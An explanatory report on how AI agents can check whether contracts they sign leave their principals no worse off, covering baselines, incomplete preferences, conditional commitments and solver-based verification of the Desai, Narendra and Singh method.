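# Checking that contracts between AI agents leave their principals no worse off when preferences are only partly known

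## What does it mean for a contract to leave a principal no worse off?

A contract is an agreement that binds two or more parties to do things for one another, as when one delivers goods and the other pays for them. People and companies often have someone else make their contracts. The principal is the person or organisation whose interests are at stake, the agent is whoever acts for the principal, and the counterparty is the other party to the contract, who may also have an agent. Purchasing officers have long served as agents, and software has begun to do so too. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as autonomous systems that act on behalf of human principals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), such agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees without asking them to approve each deal.

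Along with the task, a principal hands the agent the authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome, according to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for their users. In return, American agency law, as the American Law Institute restates it, requires the agent to be loyal, stay within its authority, keep confidences, and deal candidly and diligently. An agent can fulfil all of these duties and still sign a harmful contract if it does not know, for example, that a late delivery will halt work at the principal's factory.

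Economists mostly use the words "principal" and "agent" for a different problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a principal who delegates a task to an agent with different motives, which may withhold information or serve itself. The remedy is a contract between the two that pays the agent to act well. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). Researchers now apply this theory to AI systems. For example, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites contracts designed to remove the bad incentives that pay-per-token pricing creates in the choice of which model to run.

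The contract here is between the principal and a third party, and the agent only signs it. The natural assumption is that the agent carries out the specification it receives and has no utility of its own. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) makes this assumption about an AI system that takes instructions from a wealth manager, who takes them from a client. This is an idealisation, because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, an AI system's stated goal can differ from what people actually want, and the system and its users may then work against each other. But the assumption isolates the problem that remains even when the agent is faithful, which is that it knows too little about the principal's preferences.

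### Safe and beneficial

Suppose a company buys parts from a supplier that charges $540 and delivers in 2 days. A new supplier offers a contract at $500 with delivery in 3 days. The company is the principal, its purchasing software is the agent, and the new supplier is the counterparty. The agent knows the prices and delivery times, but it doesn't know exactly how much each day of delay costs the company, only that the amount is between $10 and $60.

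To compare the two deals, the agent needs the company's preferences, meaning its ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, set out the usual way of putting a ranking into numbers. One describes each outcome by the criteria that matter, such as price and delivery time, and looks for a function that gives outcome *x* at least as high a number as outcome *y* exactly when the person likes *x* at least as much as *y*. Economists call this a utility function. If *d* is the cost of one day's delay in dollars, a simple utility function for the company is

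*u* = −price − *d* × days.

The formula assumes that every dollar has the same value and that the third day of waiting costs as much as the second. The present supplier is then worth −540 − 2*d* and the new contract −500 − 3*d*, so signing changes the company's position by 40 − *d*. The change is +$30 if a day costs $10, zero if it costs $40, and −$20 if it costs $60.

The two properties that an agent would want to check come from Desai, Narendra and Singh (2008), in *Checking Correctness of Business Contracts via Commitments*. A contract is safe for a participant if taking part would not leave the participant worse off than otherwise, and beneficial if it would leave the participant better off than otherwise. With *c* for the outcome under the contract and *b* for the baseline, the outcome without it:

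- the contract is safe if *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*b*);
- the contract is beneficial if *u*(*c*) > *u*(*b*).

Every beneficial contract is therefore safe. If a day's delay costs the company exactly $40, the new contract is safe but not beneficial. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of language models that bargain over supply contracts, uses the economists' term "individually irrational" for a contract that brings one party a negative profit. Such a contract is unsafe relative to a baseline of no trade and no profit.

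### The outcome without the contract

These definitions depend on what "otherwise" means, and it can mean at least three things: the status quo, the best other deal on offer, or what would follow if the principal refused and the counterparty responded. The second differs from the first if, for example, a third supplier offers the same parts for $510 in 2 days. The third differs from the first if the new supplier also makes a component that the present supplier needs, and will raise the price of that component if the company turns it down, so that the present supplier has to charge $570.

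| Baseline | Without the new contract | Change from signing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | $540, 2 days | 40 − *d* | −$20 to +$30 |
| Best alternative deal | $510, 2 days | 10 − *d* | −$50 to $0 |
| Counterparty's response | $570, 2 days | 70 − *d* | +$10 to +$60 |

Whether a contract leaves a principal no worse off depends on what it is compared with. At the same price, the same contract may be better or worse than the status quo, and at best it breaks even with the best alternative. Compared with the counterparty's response, it is beneficial at every possible delay cost.

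Desai and colleagues use the word "otherwise" in their definition, but their test compares each way the contract can end with the status quo, the state before anyone has acted. They reason that a party with no safe move will do nothing and so remain where it started. This works as long as the principal's situation stays the same when it declines, and the status quo has the practical advantage that the agent can observe it. But if the company would otherwise have taken the $510 offer, it loses that offer by signing the new contract, and a check against the $540 supplier misses the loss. Comparing with the best alternative has its own weakness, since an offer that nobody has signed may fall through, and an agent that measures every contract against a hoped-for deal will turn down good ones.

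The most faithful reading of "otherwise" seems to be what would really happen without the contract, including how the counterparty would respond. But this lets the counterparty influence the baseline, so a threat can make almost any contract pass. In the last row of the table, the new contract looks beneficial only because the new supplier is prepared to make the company's present position worse.

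Philosophers writing about exploitation have met the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes harmful exploitation as leaving the victim worse off than she was, and also worse off than she was entitled to be. A deal can pass one of these baselines and fail the other. John Locke considered a captain whose ship is in distress and needs an anchor. A merchant charges him £5,000 for one that normally sells for, say, £100. If the alternative is to lose the ship, the captain gains from the purchase, and the contract is beneficial in the sense defined above. Locke still thought it unjust, because he took the going market price as the standard. A safety check against what would otherwise happen does not detect this unfairness, so a principal who cares about it also needs a baseline of entitlement.

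Legal rules can also change the baseline. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models AI agents that operate a user's account on an online platform. If the platform controls access, it can block the agent when negotiations fail. If the user has a protected right to delegate, the user and the agent can continue without a deal and keep some value. The same agreement with the platform could therefore be beneficial if the platform is allowed to block the agent, but unsafe if it is not.

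The plain version of the supplier example has no third supplier and no threat. If the company declines, its current supplier keeps charging $540 and delivering in 2 days, so all three baselines are the same.

### At signing and afterwards

A contract can look sound when it is signed and still turn out badly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. At signing, "no worse off" has to be judged by the contract's possible outcomes. The standard measure is expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

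Suppose a day's delay costs the company $20, and the new supplier delivers in 3 days nine times out of ten and in 6 days otherwise. A prompt delivery leaves the company $20 better off than the present supplier would. A late one adds four days of waiting, which cost $80 against a saving of $40, so the company loses $40. The expected change is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = +$14. The contract is therefore beneficial in expectation at signing, but there is a one in ten chance that it will leave the company worse off.

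Requiring a contract to leave the principal no worse off in every possible outcome is very strict. Fire insurance would fail the test, because it leaves the buyer worse off in any year without a fire. An agent can also act only on what it knows at signing. If a principal cannot bear a particular loss, the utility function should reflect that or a separate limit should rule the loss out, because an average over outcomes can hide it.

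Anyone judging a contract afterwards should compare the outcome with what the same events would have produced without the contract. Suppose a storm closes the roads and either supplier would have taken 6 days. The company has suffered a long delay, but it is still $40 better off than it would have been with the present supplier. Comparing the outcome with the company's position on the day of signing would blame the contract for harm the storm caused.

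The principal's values can also change after signing. If a day's delay costs the company $20 at signing and $60 by the time the parts arrive, the contract gains $20 by the earlier values and loses $20 by the later ones, and the definition of safety doesn't specify which to use. Desai and colleagues assume that valuations stay fixed while the parties carry out the contract. With fixed values and certain delivery times, as in the plain supplier example, judging the contract at signing gives the same result as judging it afterwards.

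### Unknown preferences and missing preferences

The agent's range of $10 to $60 could reflect two different situations. The company may have a definite figure, such as $35, which its production manager could supply but the agent has not been told. Or the company may have no definite figure. In that case, it would clearly give up a day to save $100 and clearly would not to save $5, but it has no settled view about amounts in between. Cailloux and Destercke call the first situation an absence of knowledge and the second a knowledge of absence.

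Both situations are common. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, explain that a program may know preferences only in part because people keep some of them private or because it has not finished asking. For preferences that are missing altogether, Cailloux and Destercke cite experiments in which people's answers depend on the form of the question. In one, people considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When 104 people were asked to choose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people were asked what figure would make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases. It seems unlikely that most of these people had a fixed exchange rate between money and clean beaches.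 A company might likewise give one answer when asked to choose a supplier and another when asked to price a day's delay.

An organisation can also lack a single ranking because its members disagree. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete ranking as the preferences on which a set of complete rankings all agree. If the warehouse thinks a day's delay costs $60 and the finance department thinks it costs $10, the company prefers one option to another only when both departments do.

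This reading explains why one test can serve for both unknown and missing preferences. When the company has a figure that the agent does not know, the agent can list every utility function that agrees with what it does know. These are the compatible utility functions, and in the example there is one for each value of *d* from $10 to $60. The agent can be sure that the contract is safe if all of them rank it at least as high as the baseline. When the company has no figure, a set of utility functions can represent the incomplete ranking itself. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) states that *x* is at least as good as *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in the set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists for rankings of gambles that satisfy the other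 standard axioms of expected utility, provided the possible prizes form a compact metric space (prices and delivery times within fixed closed ranges would do). If the two sets are the same, the agent does the same calculation in both cases. At a price of $475, signing would change the company's position by 65 − *d*, which lies between +$5 and +$55, so the agent could sign whether the figure was unknown or missing.

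At $500 the utility functions rank the contract differently, so it matters whether the company has a figure the agent doesn't know or has no figure at all. A company gains $5 if its figure is $35 and loses $10 if its figure is $50, and the agent can ask which it is. A company with no figure cannot answer, and for it the contract is neither better than the present supplier, nor worse, nor equally good. "No worse off" then becomes ambiguous, because the contract is not worse than the baseline but is not at least as good either. Under the unanimity rule, only a contract that is at least as good as the baseline counts as safe.

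Cailloux and Destercke note that the agent must also interpret the company's statements differently if the company's ranking may be incomplete. Suppose the company reports that it does not prefer its present supplier to the new one. If its ranking is complete, the agent may conclude that the new contract is at least as good, and so safe. If the company may have no ranking of the two, the agent has learned only that the present supplier is not preferred, which does not show that the new contract is safe.

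Desai and colleagues ask whether a contract is safe or beneficial given partial knowledge of a participant's preferences. From here on, this report addresses that question, treating preferences as settled but only partly known. The company has some true value of *d*, and the contract at $500 is either safe or unsafe for it, but the agent must decide whether to sign without knowing which.

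## How is a contract written as a set of conditional commitments?

To test a contract, a program needs a description of it from which it can work out every way the contract might end. Legal prose rarely provides one. Desai and colleagues therefore represent a contract as a set of conditional commitments, each with four parts:

CC(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

The debtor undertakes to the creditor that it will bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. In the supplier example, let *pay* stand for the company's payment of $500 and *deliver* for the arrival of the parts within 3 days. The new supplier's promise is then

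CC(supplier, company, *pay*, *deliver*).

The 2008 paper calls the antecedent the "precondition" and the consequent the "condition", but most later work uses the terms above.

### The life of one commitment

At any moment a commitment is in one of five states, and each party can attach a value to each state.

| State | How the supplier's commitment gets there | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
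| Active | The supplier makes its offer | Delivery, if the company pays |
| Expired | The time for payment runs out and nobody has acted | Nothing |
| Base | The company pays | Delivery, with no further condition |
| Satisfied | The supplier delivers | Nothing more |
| Violated | The company has paid and the time for delivery runs out | Any penalty for the breach |

The offer creates the commitment. Payment detaches it by making its condition true, which leaves CC(supplier, company, true, *deliver*). Delivery discharges it. An active commitment cannot be violated without first being detached, so a supplier that keeps its parts because the company never paid has not violated it. If the supplier delivers before the company pays, the commitment goes straight from active to satisfied. Telang and Singh, in *Specifying and Verifying Cross-Organizational Business Models*, add that it stays satisfied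 if the payment arrives later.

The parties can also change a commitment without performing it, using operations defined in *Commitments* (Singh, 2019). Delegation replaces the debtor, as when the supplier hands the delivery to a haulier. Assignment replaces the creditor, as when the supplier sells its invoice to a bank, so the company owes the bank. The creditor can also release the debtor from the commitment, or the debtor can cancel it.

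In Singh's version of delegation, the original debtor remains ultimately responsible, so the company could still hold the supplier to its promise if the haulier lost the parts. Desai and colleagues make the same assumption in their examples but note that business practice varies. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) treats cancelling as a violation if the debtor cancels after the antecedent holds, but as mere termination if it cancels before. The supplier can therefore withdraw without breach until the company pays. If the company has already given up its $540 supplier when the supplier withdraws, it may end up worse off even though nobody has violated a commitment.

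### Two commitments make the supplier contract

The supplier's commitment does not oblige the company to pay. The full contract needs a second commitment in the other direction:

- CC(supplier, company, *pay*, *deliver*)
- CC(company, supplier, *deliver*, *pay*)

*Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Chopra) shows how ordinary messages create such a pair of commitments. The seller's offer creates the first, and the buyer's acceptance creates the second. If the buyer instead rejects the offer, the rejection releases the seller from the first commitment.

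Suppose the company accepts and then pays at once. The contract can continue in two ways:

| Event | Supplier's commitment | Company's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The company accepts the offer | Active | Active |
| The company pays $500 | Base | Satisfied |
| *If the contract succeeds:* the parts arrive on day 3 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| *If it fails:* day 3 passes without the parts | Violated | Satisfied |

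The payment changes both commitments, because *pay* is the antecedent of one and the consequent of the other. In the failed run, the company has done everything it promised but has neither the parts nor its $500. In another run, neither side acts, both commitments expire, and the company keeps buying from its current supplier.

A contract can leave the company worse off even if both parties satisfy their commitments. If *deliver* meant only that the parts arrive, with no 3-day limit, a delivery on day 6 would satisfy the supplier's commitment. The company could still end up worse off than if it had stayed with its present supplier.

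Desai and colleagues leave deadlines out of the commitments and treat timeouts as events that no agent controls. In *Cupid*, Chopra and Singh (2015) designed a language in which commitments include their deadlines. In Singh's example, a merchant quotes a discount price. If the customer orders and pays at least 90% of the quoted amount within ten days, the merchant must ship within five days of the payment. If the merchant violates this commitment, a second one requires it to refund the payment within nine days.

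### Who goes first?

The antecedent and consequent of a conditional commitment can come about in either order. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio, 2011) points out that a debtor may bring about the consequent even though the antecedent does not hold, which is often convenient. Singh and Chopra give the example of restaurants, where customers usually pay after eating but do nothing wrong by paying early.

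But the freedom can also leave a contract stuck. If the company's agent insists on receiving the parts before it pays, and the supplier's agent insists on payment before it delivers, each will wait for the other until both commitments expire. Telang and Singh say that a pair of reciprocal commitments needs some mechanism to break this symmetry.

A contract with only one commitment can leave whoever moves first unprotected. Desai and colleagues consider a sale in which the only commitment is the seller's promise to deliver the goods if the buyer pays. A seller who ships first has satisfied that commitment, but the buyer has not promised to pay, and a buyer who dislikes paying will keep both the goods and the money.

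A protocol deals with such cases by adding rules about the actions, and the 2008 paper uses two kinds. A precedence rule, *a* ≺ *b*, means that *a* must occur before *b*. An exclusion rule, *a* XOR *b*, means that exactly one of the two must occur. For example, *accept* XOR *reject* would require the company to give the supplier exactly one answer. In the one-commitment sale, the rule *pay* ≺ *deliver* protects the seller from having to ship before the buyer has paid.

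In the supplier contract, the same rule puts the company at risk because the company must pay $500 before it receives any parts. The opposite rule, *deliver* ≺ *pay*, would put the supplier at risk. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe a compromise in which the customer pays a deposit, the merchant delivers, and the customer then pays the rest. With a $100 deposit, the company would risk $100 instead of $500 while it waited for the parts. Two contracts with the same price and delivery time can therefore differ in safety because of their protocols alone.

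### The Foamtec contract

Desai and colleagues take their motivating example from a real document, AMFS and Foamtec's *Manufacturing Agreement* (1998). AMFS, a sales company, was to buy raw material from Foamex USA and sell it to Foamtec, a Singapore affiliate of Foamex USA. Foamtec would turn the material into foam products, using machinery and technology from AMFS, and sell them back to AMFS. AMFS would then sell them to Hewlett-Packard and other approved customers. One way to write the core of the agreement as commitments is:

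| Debtor | Creditor | Antecedent | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMFS | Foamtec | True | AMFS supplies the raw material |
| Foamtec | AMFS | AMFS supplies the raw material | Foamtec pays for it |
| Foamtec | AMFS | AMFS supplies the raw material | Foamtec delivers finished products |
| AMFS | Foamtec | Foamtec delivers finished products | AMFS pays for them |
| AMFS | Foamtec | Foamtec delivers finished products | AMFS sells them to the customers |

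Foamtec cannot make the products until it has the material, and AMFS cannot resell them until it has them, so the protocol needs two precedence rules. The payments need no such rule because the parties settle them every quarter.

The 2008 paper describes this as an agreement among four participants, Foamex, AMFS, Foamtec and a customer, but only AMFS and Foamtec are parties to the document. Foamex USA promises nothing in it, and Foamtec is the creditor of AMFS's promise to supply Hewlett-Packard. If an agent checking the contract for AMFS listed Foamex USA as a debtor, it would count on a supply of raw material that nobody had promised, unless Foamex USA had signed a separate contract.

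### Promises that depend on someone else

AMFS's first commitment raises the question of whether the debtor can do what it promised, which the five states do not cover. Desai and colleagues set this question aside by assuming that agents satisfy or violate commitments entirely by choice. They count a failure caused by reserving too few resources as the debtor's choice.

In an example from *Commitments with Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and colleagues, 2011), a physician promises a patient that, if the patient shows signs of heart trouble, a laboratory will run tests and a specialist will evaluate the results. The physician can't perform either task. The laboratory and the specialist have what the paper calls innate control, because they can perform the tasks themselves. The physician can acquire social control by getting commitments from both of them.

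In this theory, a commitment is "safe" if its debtor has enough control to guarantee discharging it, assuming everyone else keeps their own commitments. AMFS's promise to supply Foamtec therefore becomes safe only once AMFS has a matching promise from Foamex USA.

This differs from the safety of a contract. If the company has $500 in the bank, its commitment to pay the new supplier is safe in the sense of Marengo and colleagues. But if a day's delay costs the company $60, the contract still leaves it $20 worse off. Singh and Chopra use "safety" in yet another sense, to mean that a system of agents never enters an undesirable state, such as one in which a shipment reaches a buyer that was expecting a confirmation first.

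The physician also promises that the specialist will evaluate the results after the tests. A protocol rule could require this order, but it would not settle who is at fault if the steps happen out of order. Marengo and colleagues give the example of a rule that a physician's referral must come before a surgeon's procedure. If the surgeon operates without a referral, the rule leaves it unclear whether the physician should have made the referral sooner or the surgeon should have waited. They therefore write the order into the commitment itself, as *test* · *evaluate*, which makes the debtor, here the physician, responsible for it. Once the laboratory has run the tests, the physician still owes the evaluation. If the specialist evaluates first, testing afterwards cannot fulfil the promise. The physician therefore needs the specialist to promise an evaluation after the test, since a promise only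 to evaluate would not secure the order.

An antecedent that requires events to happen in a particular order favours the debtor. For example, an insurer that promises to reimburse a patient if approval comes before the procedure owes nothing to a patient who has the procedure first and asks for approval afterwards.

Desai, Chopra and Singh (2007), in *Representing and Reasoning About Commitments in Business Processes*, had already extended the notation in two other ways. Their formalisation lets one commitment contain another, and it handles operations that happen at the same time. Singh gives an example of the first:

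C(seller, buyer, *pay*, C(shipper, buyer, true, *deliver goods*)).

Here the seller promises that, if the buyer pays, the shipper will owe the buyer the goods. The seller meets this commitment as soon as the shipper commits to deliver, so if the goods never arrive, the buyer has a claim against the shipper but not the seller. A buyer who wants the seller to answer for the delivery needs a commitment whose consequent is the delivery itself. When the company pays just as the supplier cancels, the rule in Meneguzzi and colleagues is that the supplier is free if the cancellation came first and in breach if the payment did.

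### From contract text to commitments

Desai and colleagues automate much of the later analysis, but they leave a human designer to translate the legal text into commitments. The Foamtec agreement illustrates how much can be lost at this step.

Some terms of the Foamtec agreement involve arithmetic. AMFS receives 65% of the profits in the first year and Foamtec 35%, and by the sixth year the shares have reversed. On a profit of $100,000, AMFS's share falls from $65,000 to $35,000, yet a commitment whose consequent is simply "AMFS receives its share" is satisfied in both years. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of commitments built from plain true-or-false statements, which cannot, for example, treat payments of $6 and $4 as a payment of $10. Their own version uses variables for amounts. The Foamtec agreement would need something similar for its quarterly payments,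 because the parties offset what they owe each other.

The agreement also lets a party repair a breach, whereas a violated commitment in the 2008 life cycle stays violated. A party in default receives a notice and has 30 days to begin correcting the default. If it does so in good faith and finishes within a reasonable time, the parties proceed as if there had been no notice. A program with only the five states would still record a lasting violation.

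Changes of party are another difficulty. Under the agreement, neither side may transfer its interest without the other's written consent, except that Foamtec has the right to buy out AMFS after three years. A model that lets creditors assign their claims freely would therefore misrepresent the agreement. According to FloorDaily's *Advanced Materials Amends Deal With Foamex Asia*, a later amendment replaced Advanced Materials with Foamex Asia as the vendor of record. Advanced Materials expected a significant drop in reported revenue but kept its share of the profits, so a translation that recorded only the profit share would show no change.

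The hardest terms to translate are probably "good faith" and "reasonable", which appear throughout the agreement. An agent can observe whether a payment has arrived, but the two companies' appointees decide whether a party estimated the profits in good faith. If they cannot agree, three arbitrators in Singapore decide under California law. The translator can replace such a term with a definite threshold, which changes the contract, or keep it as a condition for someone else to judge, in which case the program cannot determine by itself whether the commitment is satisfied.

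A commitment can also be written down incorrectly. In their one-commitment sale, Desai and colleagues print the promise as CC(B, S, *pay*, *goods*), which makes the buyer the debtor, although their explanation only makes sense if the seller owes the goods. A human reader can correct this from the context, but a program that starts from the formula would have the buyer deliver goods to the seller, and would check the wrong contract without any sign of error. A lawyer or a language model could make the same mistake when writing a formula, so the agent has reason to compare the commitments with the original text before it relies on the result of the check.

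## How does a program check that a contract is safe or beneficial?

A contract written as commitments can end in only a limited number of ways, so a program can list the endings and compare them. The program by Desai and colleagues checks the contract for one party at a time. It works out which actions the parties would choose, finds the endings those actions lead to, and tests whether every one of those endings is better for that party than the starting state (beneficial) or at least no worse (safe).

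The program therefore has to know something about how the parties value each state. A state is a set of facts, such as "the buyer has paid" and "the seller's commitment is satisfied", and each party assigns a number to each fact. If a buyer pays $5, the payment is worth −$5 to the buyer. Keeping the promise to pay is a separate fact with its own value, which may reflect a better reputation.

### What the program assumes about values

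An agent rarely has all of these numbers, so the program also relies on 14 general constraints on what they can be. The constraints on the cost of acting, on the creditor's gain and on adding values together come from *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007), and Desai and colleagues added the rest. In the table, the debtor promises *q* in return for *p*, and *v* is the value to the party named at the top of the column.

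| Assumption | Debtor | Creditor |
|---|---|---|
| Acting is costly, and owing an action is less bad than performing it | *v*(*q*) < *v*(base) < 0 | |
| Being owed something is good, and receiving it is better | | *v*(*q*) > *v*(base) > 0 |
| Keeping a commitment has value, but less than performance costs | *v*(satisfied) > 0 and *v*(satisfied) + *v*(*q*) < 0 | *v*(satisfied) = 0 |
| Violation costs the debtor more than performance | *v*(violated) < *v*(*q*) + *v*(satisfied) | *v*(violated) = 0 |
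| Debtors create only commitments that benefit them | *v*(*p*) + *v*(*q*) + *v*(satisfied) > *v*(active) > 0 | |
| An expired commitment is worth nothing | *v*(expired) = 0 | *v*(expired) = 0 |
| Values add up | *v*(*x* and *y*) = *v*(*x*) + *v*(*y*) | *v*(*x* and *y*) = *v*(*x*) + *v*(*y*) |

Some of these assumptions are stronger than they look. Yolum and Singh point out that for a perfectly honest and competent debtor, owing an action is exactly as burdensome as performing it. The 2008 version excludes such a debtor because it requires owing to be strictly less burdensome. It also excludes gifts, because it assumes that keeping a promise never makes up for the burden of performing the action. A debtor can therefore benefit from a commitment only if it values the antecedent.

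The formula assigns zero to a violated commitment, which can understate the creditor's outcome because it leaves out the compensation that the accompanying text allows for. If a company pays $500 and receives nothing, the formula gives a loss of $500 unless the designer adds the refund as a separate fact.

The assumption that debtors create only beneficial commitments is the most troublesome one for an agent checking a contract for its own principal. In the supplier example, the company's promise to pay gains it 40 − *d*, where *d* is the cost of a day's delay, leaving aside any value the company places on keeping its word. The constraint requires this number to be positive, which is exactly what the agent is trying to check. If a day's delay costs $60, the constraint is false, and a program that relies on it will report a benefit that does not exist. Desai and colleagues say that only some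 of the constraints may hold in a given business environment. An agent should drop this one for its own principal unless it has independent reason to believe the constraint holds.

### A purchase with no, one and two commitments

Desai and colleagues illustrate the constraints with a small purchase. The goods cost the seller 4 to supply and are worth 6 to the buyer. At a price of 5, each side gains 1. A party that satisfies its commitment gains another 2. If there is a violation, the seller loses 3 and the buyer loses 4. These numbers meet all 14 constraints, so the constraints do not contradict one another.

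The table gives the seller's result first and the buyer's second.

| What happens | No commitments | Seller's commitment only | Both commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Only the buyer performs | 5, −5 | 2, −5 | 2, −3 |
| Only the seller performs | −4, 6 | −2, 6 | −2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without commitments, each party does better by keeping what it has, whatever the other does. If the buyer pays, the seller gets 5 by keeping the goods and 1 by sending them. If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller gets 0 by keeping them and −4 by sending them. The buyer has the same incentive, so nobody trades. Not trading is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

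With the seller's commitment, a seller who has been paid prefers to deliver, getting 3 instead of 2. But if the goods arrive, the buyer still gets 6 by not paying and 1 by paying, so there is still no trade. This result depends on the parties choosing at the same time. If the protocol requires payment first, and the buyer knows that the seller is rational, the seller's commitment alone is enough. The buyer pays, the seller delivers, and the buyer ends with 1 instead of 0.

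With both commitments, trade is an equilibrium worth 3 to each side, but there is a second equilibrium in which neither party performs. If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller loses 2 by delivering and nothing by holding back. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer loses 3 by paying. Trade is therefore not a dominant strategy, meaning one that each party should follow whatever the other does, although Desai and colleagues call it one in the paper these payoffs come from. When the parties move at the same time, delivering has the higher expected payoff for the seller only if the chance of payment is above two thirds, and paying has the higher expected payoff for the buyer only if the chance of delivery is above three quarters. An agent that finds a good equilibrium still has to work out how the parties would reach it.

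Yolum and Singh propose that the parties commit in small steps. In their example, a customer first offers to pay if the goods arrive. The merchant then commits to deliver, the customer commits to pay, the merchant delivers and the customer pays. Over these five steps, the customer's position goes from 0 to −0.25, 0.75, 0.5, 1.5 and finally 1. Each step lowers the position of the party who takes it and raises the other party's position by a larger amount. Neither party is ever more than 0.25 below its starting point, although these figures count the other party's unfulfilled promises as assets.

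Each party gains 3, of which 1 comes from the trade itself and 2 from the value it places on keeping its word. The trade depends on this extra value, because a seller who takes the payment and keeps the goods ends with 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than the 1 from the trade alone. With these penalties, keeping a promise has to be worth more than 1 to each side. Heavier penalties could make the extra value unnecessary. If violation cost the seller 5 and the buyer 6, a party that cheated would end with 0 and an honest one with 1, even if keeping a promise were worth nothing.

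The extra value can also make a losing trade look beneficial. Suppose the goods cost the seller 6 instead of 4 and violation costs it 5. The seller then loses 1 on the sale but gains 2 by keeping its word, for a total of +1, so the contract passes as beneficial. A principal that cares only about money would be worse off. An agent should count a value for kept promises only if its principal actually has one, and should count only the reputation that the principal would not have earned without this contract.

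### From a protocol to a formula

Once a designer has written down the commitments and the protocol's rules, a program called CCalc produces a transition system, which is a map of every state the contract can be in and the actions and timeouts that lead from one state to another. Desai and colleagues use the example of a purchase in which only the seller makes a commitment. The seller makes an offer, and then payment and delivery may come in either order. This gives seven states. Adding up the values above, leaving out the cost of making the offer, gives each party's position in each state.

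| State | How it comes about | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody has acted | 0 | 0 |
| Offered | The seller makes the offer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expired | Time runs out on the offer | 0 | 0 |
| Paid | The buyer pays first | 2 | −1 |
| Delivered | The seller delivers first | −2 | 6 |
| Completed | Both have performed | 3 | 1 |
| Violated | The buyer has paid and time runs out on delivery | 2 | −5 |

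The program has to determine which of these states the contract can end in. It cannot end in "Paid", because the seller still owes the goods and will either deliver or run out of time. In "Delivered", the buyer has promised nothing and would drop from 6 to 1 by paying, so the contract ends there as long as the buyer prefers to keep its money.

Three routines turn the map into a formula:

- *choice* states the conditions under which a party would take a given action. The action has to be better than each alternative, including doing nothing.
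- *better* compares two actions. If the first leads to an ending, the party must value that ending above the endings that the second could lead to. If it leads to a state where the contract continues, some party must have an action there that it would choose. If it works only when another party acts at the same time, that party must choose to join in.
- *rbup-correct* combines the results for one party. Its name stands for "rationally beneficially uni-correct under a protocol", that is, beneficial to one party when everyone is rational and follows the protocol. It starts at the beginning and requires each ending that the parties' choices lead to to be worth more than the starting state.

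The program checks safety by replacing "more than" with "at least as much as". To check a contract for everyone, it runs the same test for each party.

The result is a long formula made of comparisons such as "the seller values Completed above Start". A program called a SAT solver then looks for a way to make the formula true. The 14 constraints settle some comparisons. For example, the seller prefers Completed to Violated because violation leaves a debtor worse off than performance. Other comparisons stay open, either because a state contains several commitments with conflicting effects or because nobody knows the counterparty's preferences. The designer decides these, or the solver assumes that they are false. If the contract fails, the designer can change its terms or its protocol and run the check again. If the solver can satisfy the formula, then some preferences would make the contract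 correct, but this does not guarantee that the contract is correct.

Assuming that an open comparison is false can hide a loss. The formula does not count a bad ending against the contract if the contract would not end there. "Delivered" is an ending only if the buyer prefers keeping its money to paying. In this purchase, the constraint that acting is costly implies that the buyer does, so the seller's loss of 2 counts against the contract. If the comparison were open and the solver assumed it was false, the program would treat "Delivered" as a stage on the way to payment and would not count the loss. A cautious program would choose, for each open comparison, whichever answer is worse for its principal.

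A plain SAT solver also can't do arithmetic. Unless someone adds a rule against such cycles, it can treat *A* as better than *B*, *B* as better than *C*, and *C* as better than *A*. Newer contract checkers use SMT solvers, which can handle numbers. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) uses one called Z3 to check agreements for the sale of companies. In one example, a sale closes on day 28. The deadlines for a warranty claim, its repair and any damages run until day 84, but the contract bars all warranty claims after day 70. The tool, ContractCheck, looks for such conflicts and for at least one way to carry out the whole contract. It doesn't check whether a party gains, so a buyer could carry out a contract that passes and still lose money. The same kind of solver could, however, handle the comparisons of value in the 2008 method.

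### Where the printed routine departs from its explanation

The pseudocode of *rbup-correct* does not match its explanation in the text. According to the text, if a party chooses an action, every ending that results must be good for the principal. The pseudocode instead requires, for every available action, both that the party chooses it and that its endings are good.

Suppose the company can accept or reject an offer. The printed formula requires the company to prefer accepting to rejecting and also rejecting to accepting. No preferences can meet both requirements, so the routine as printed would fail any contract that gives a party a real choice.

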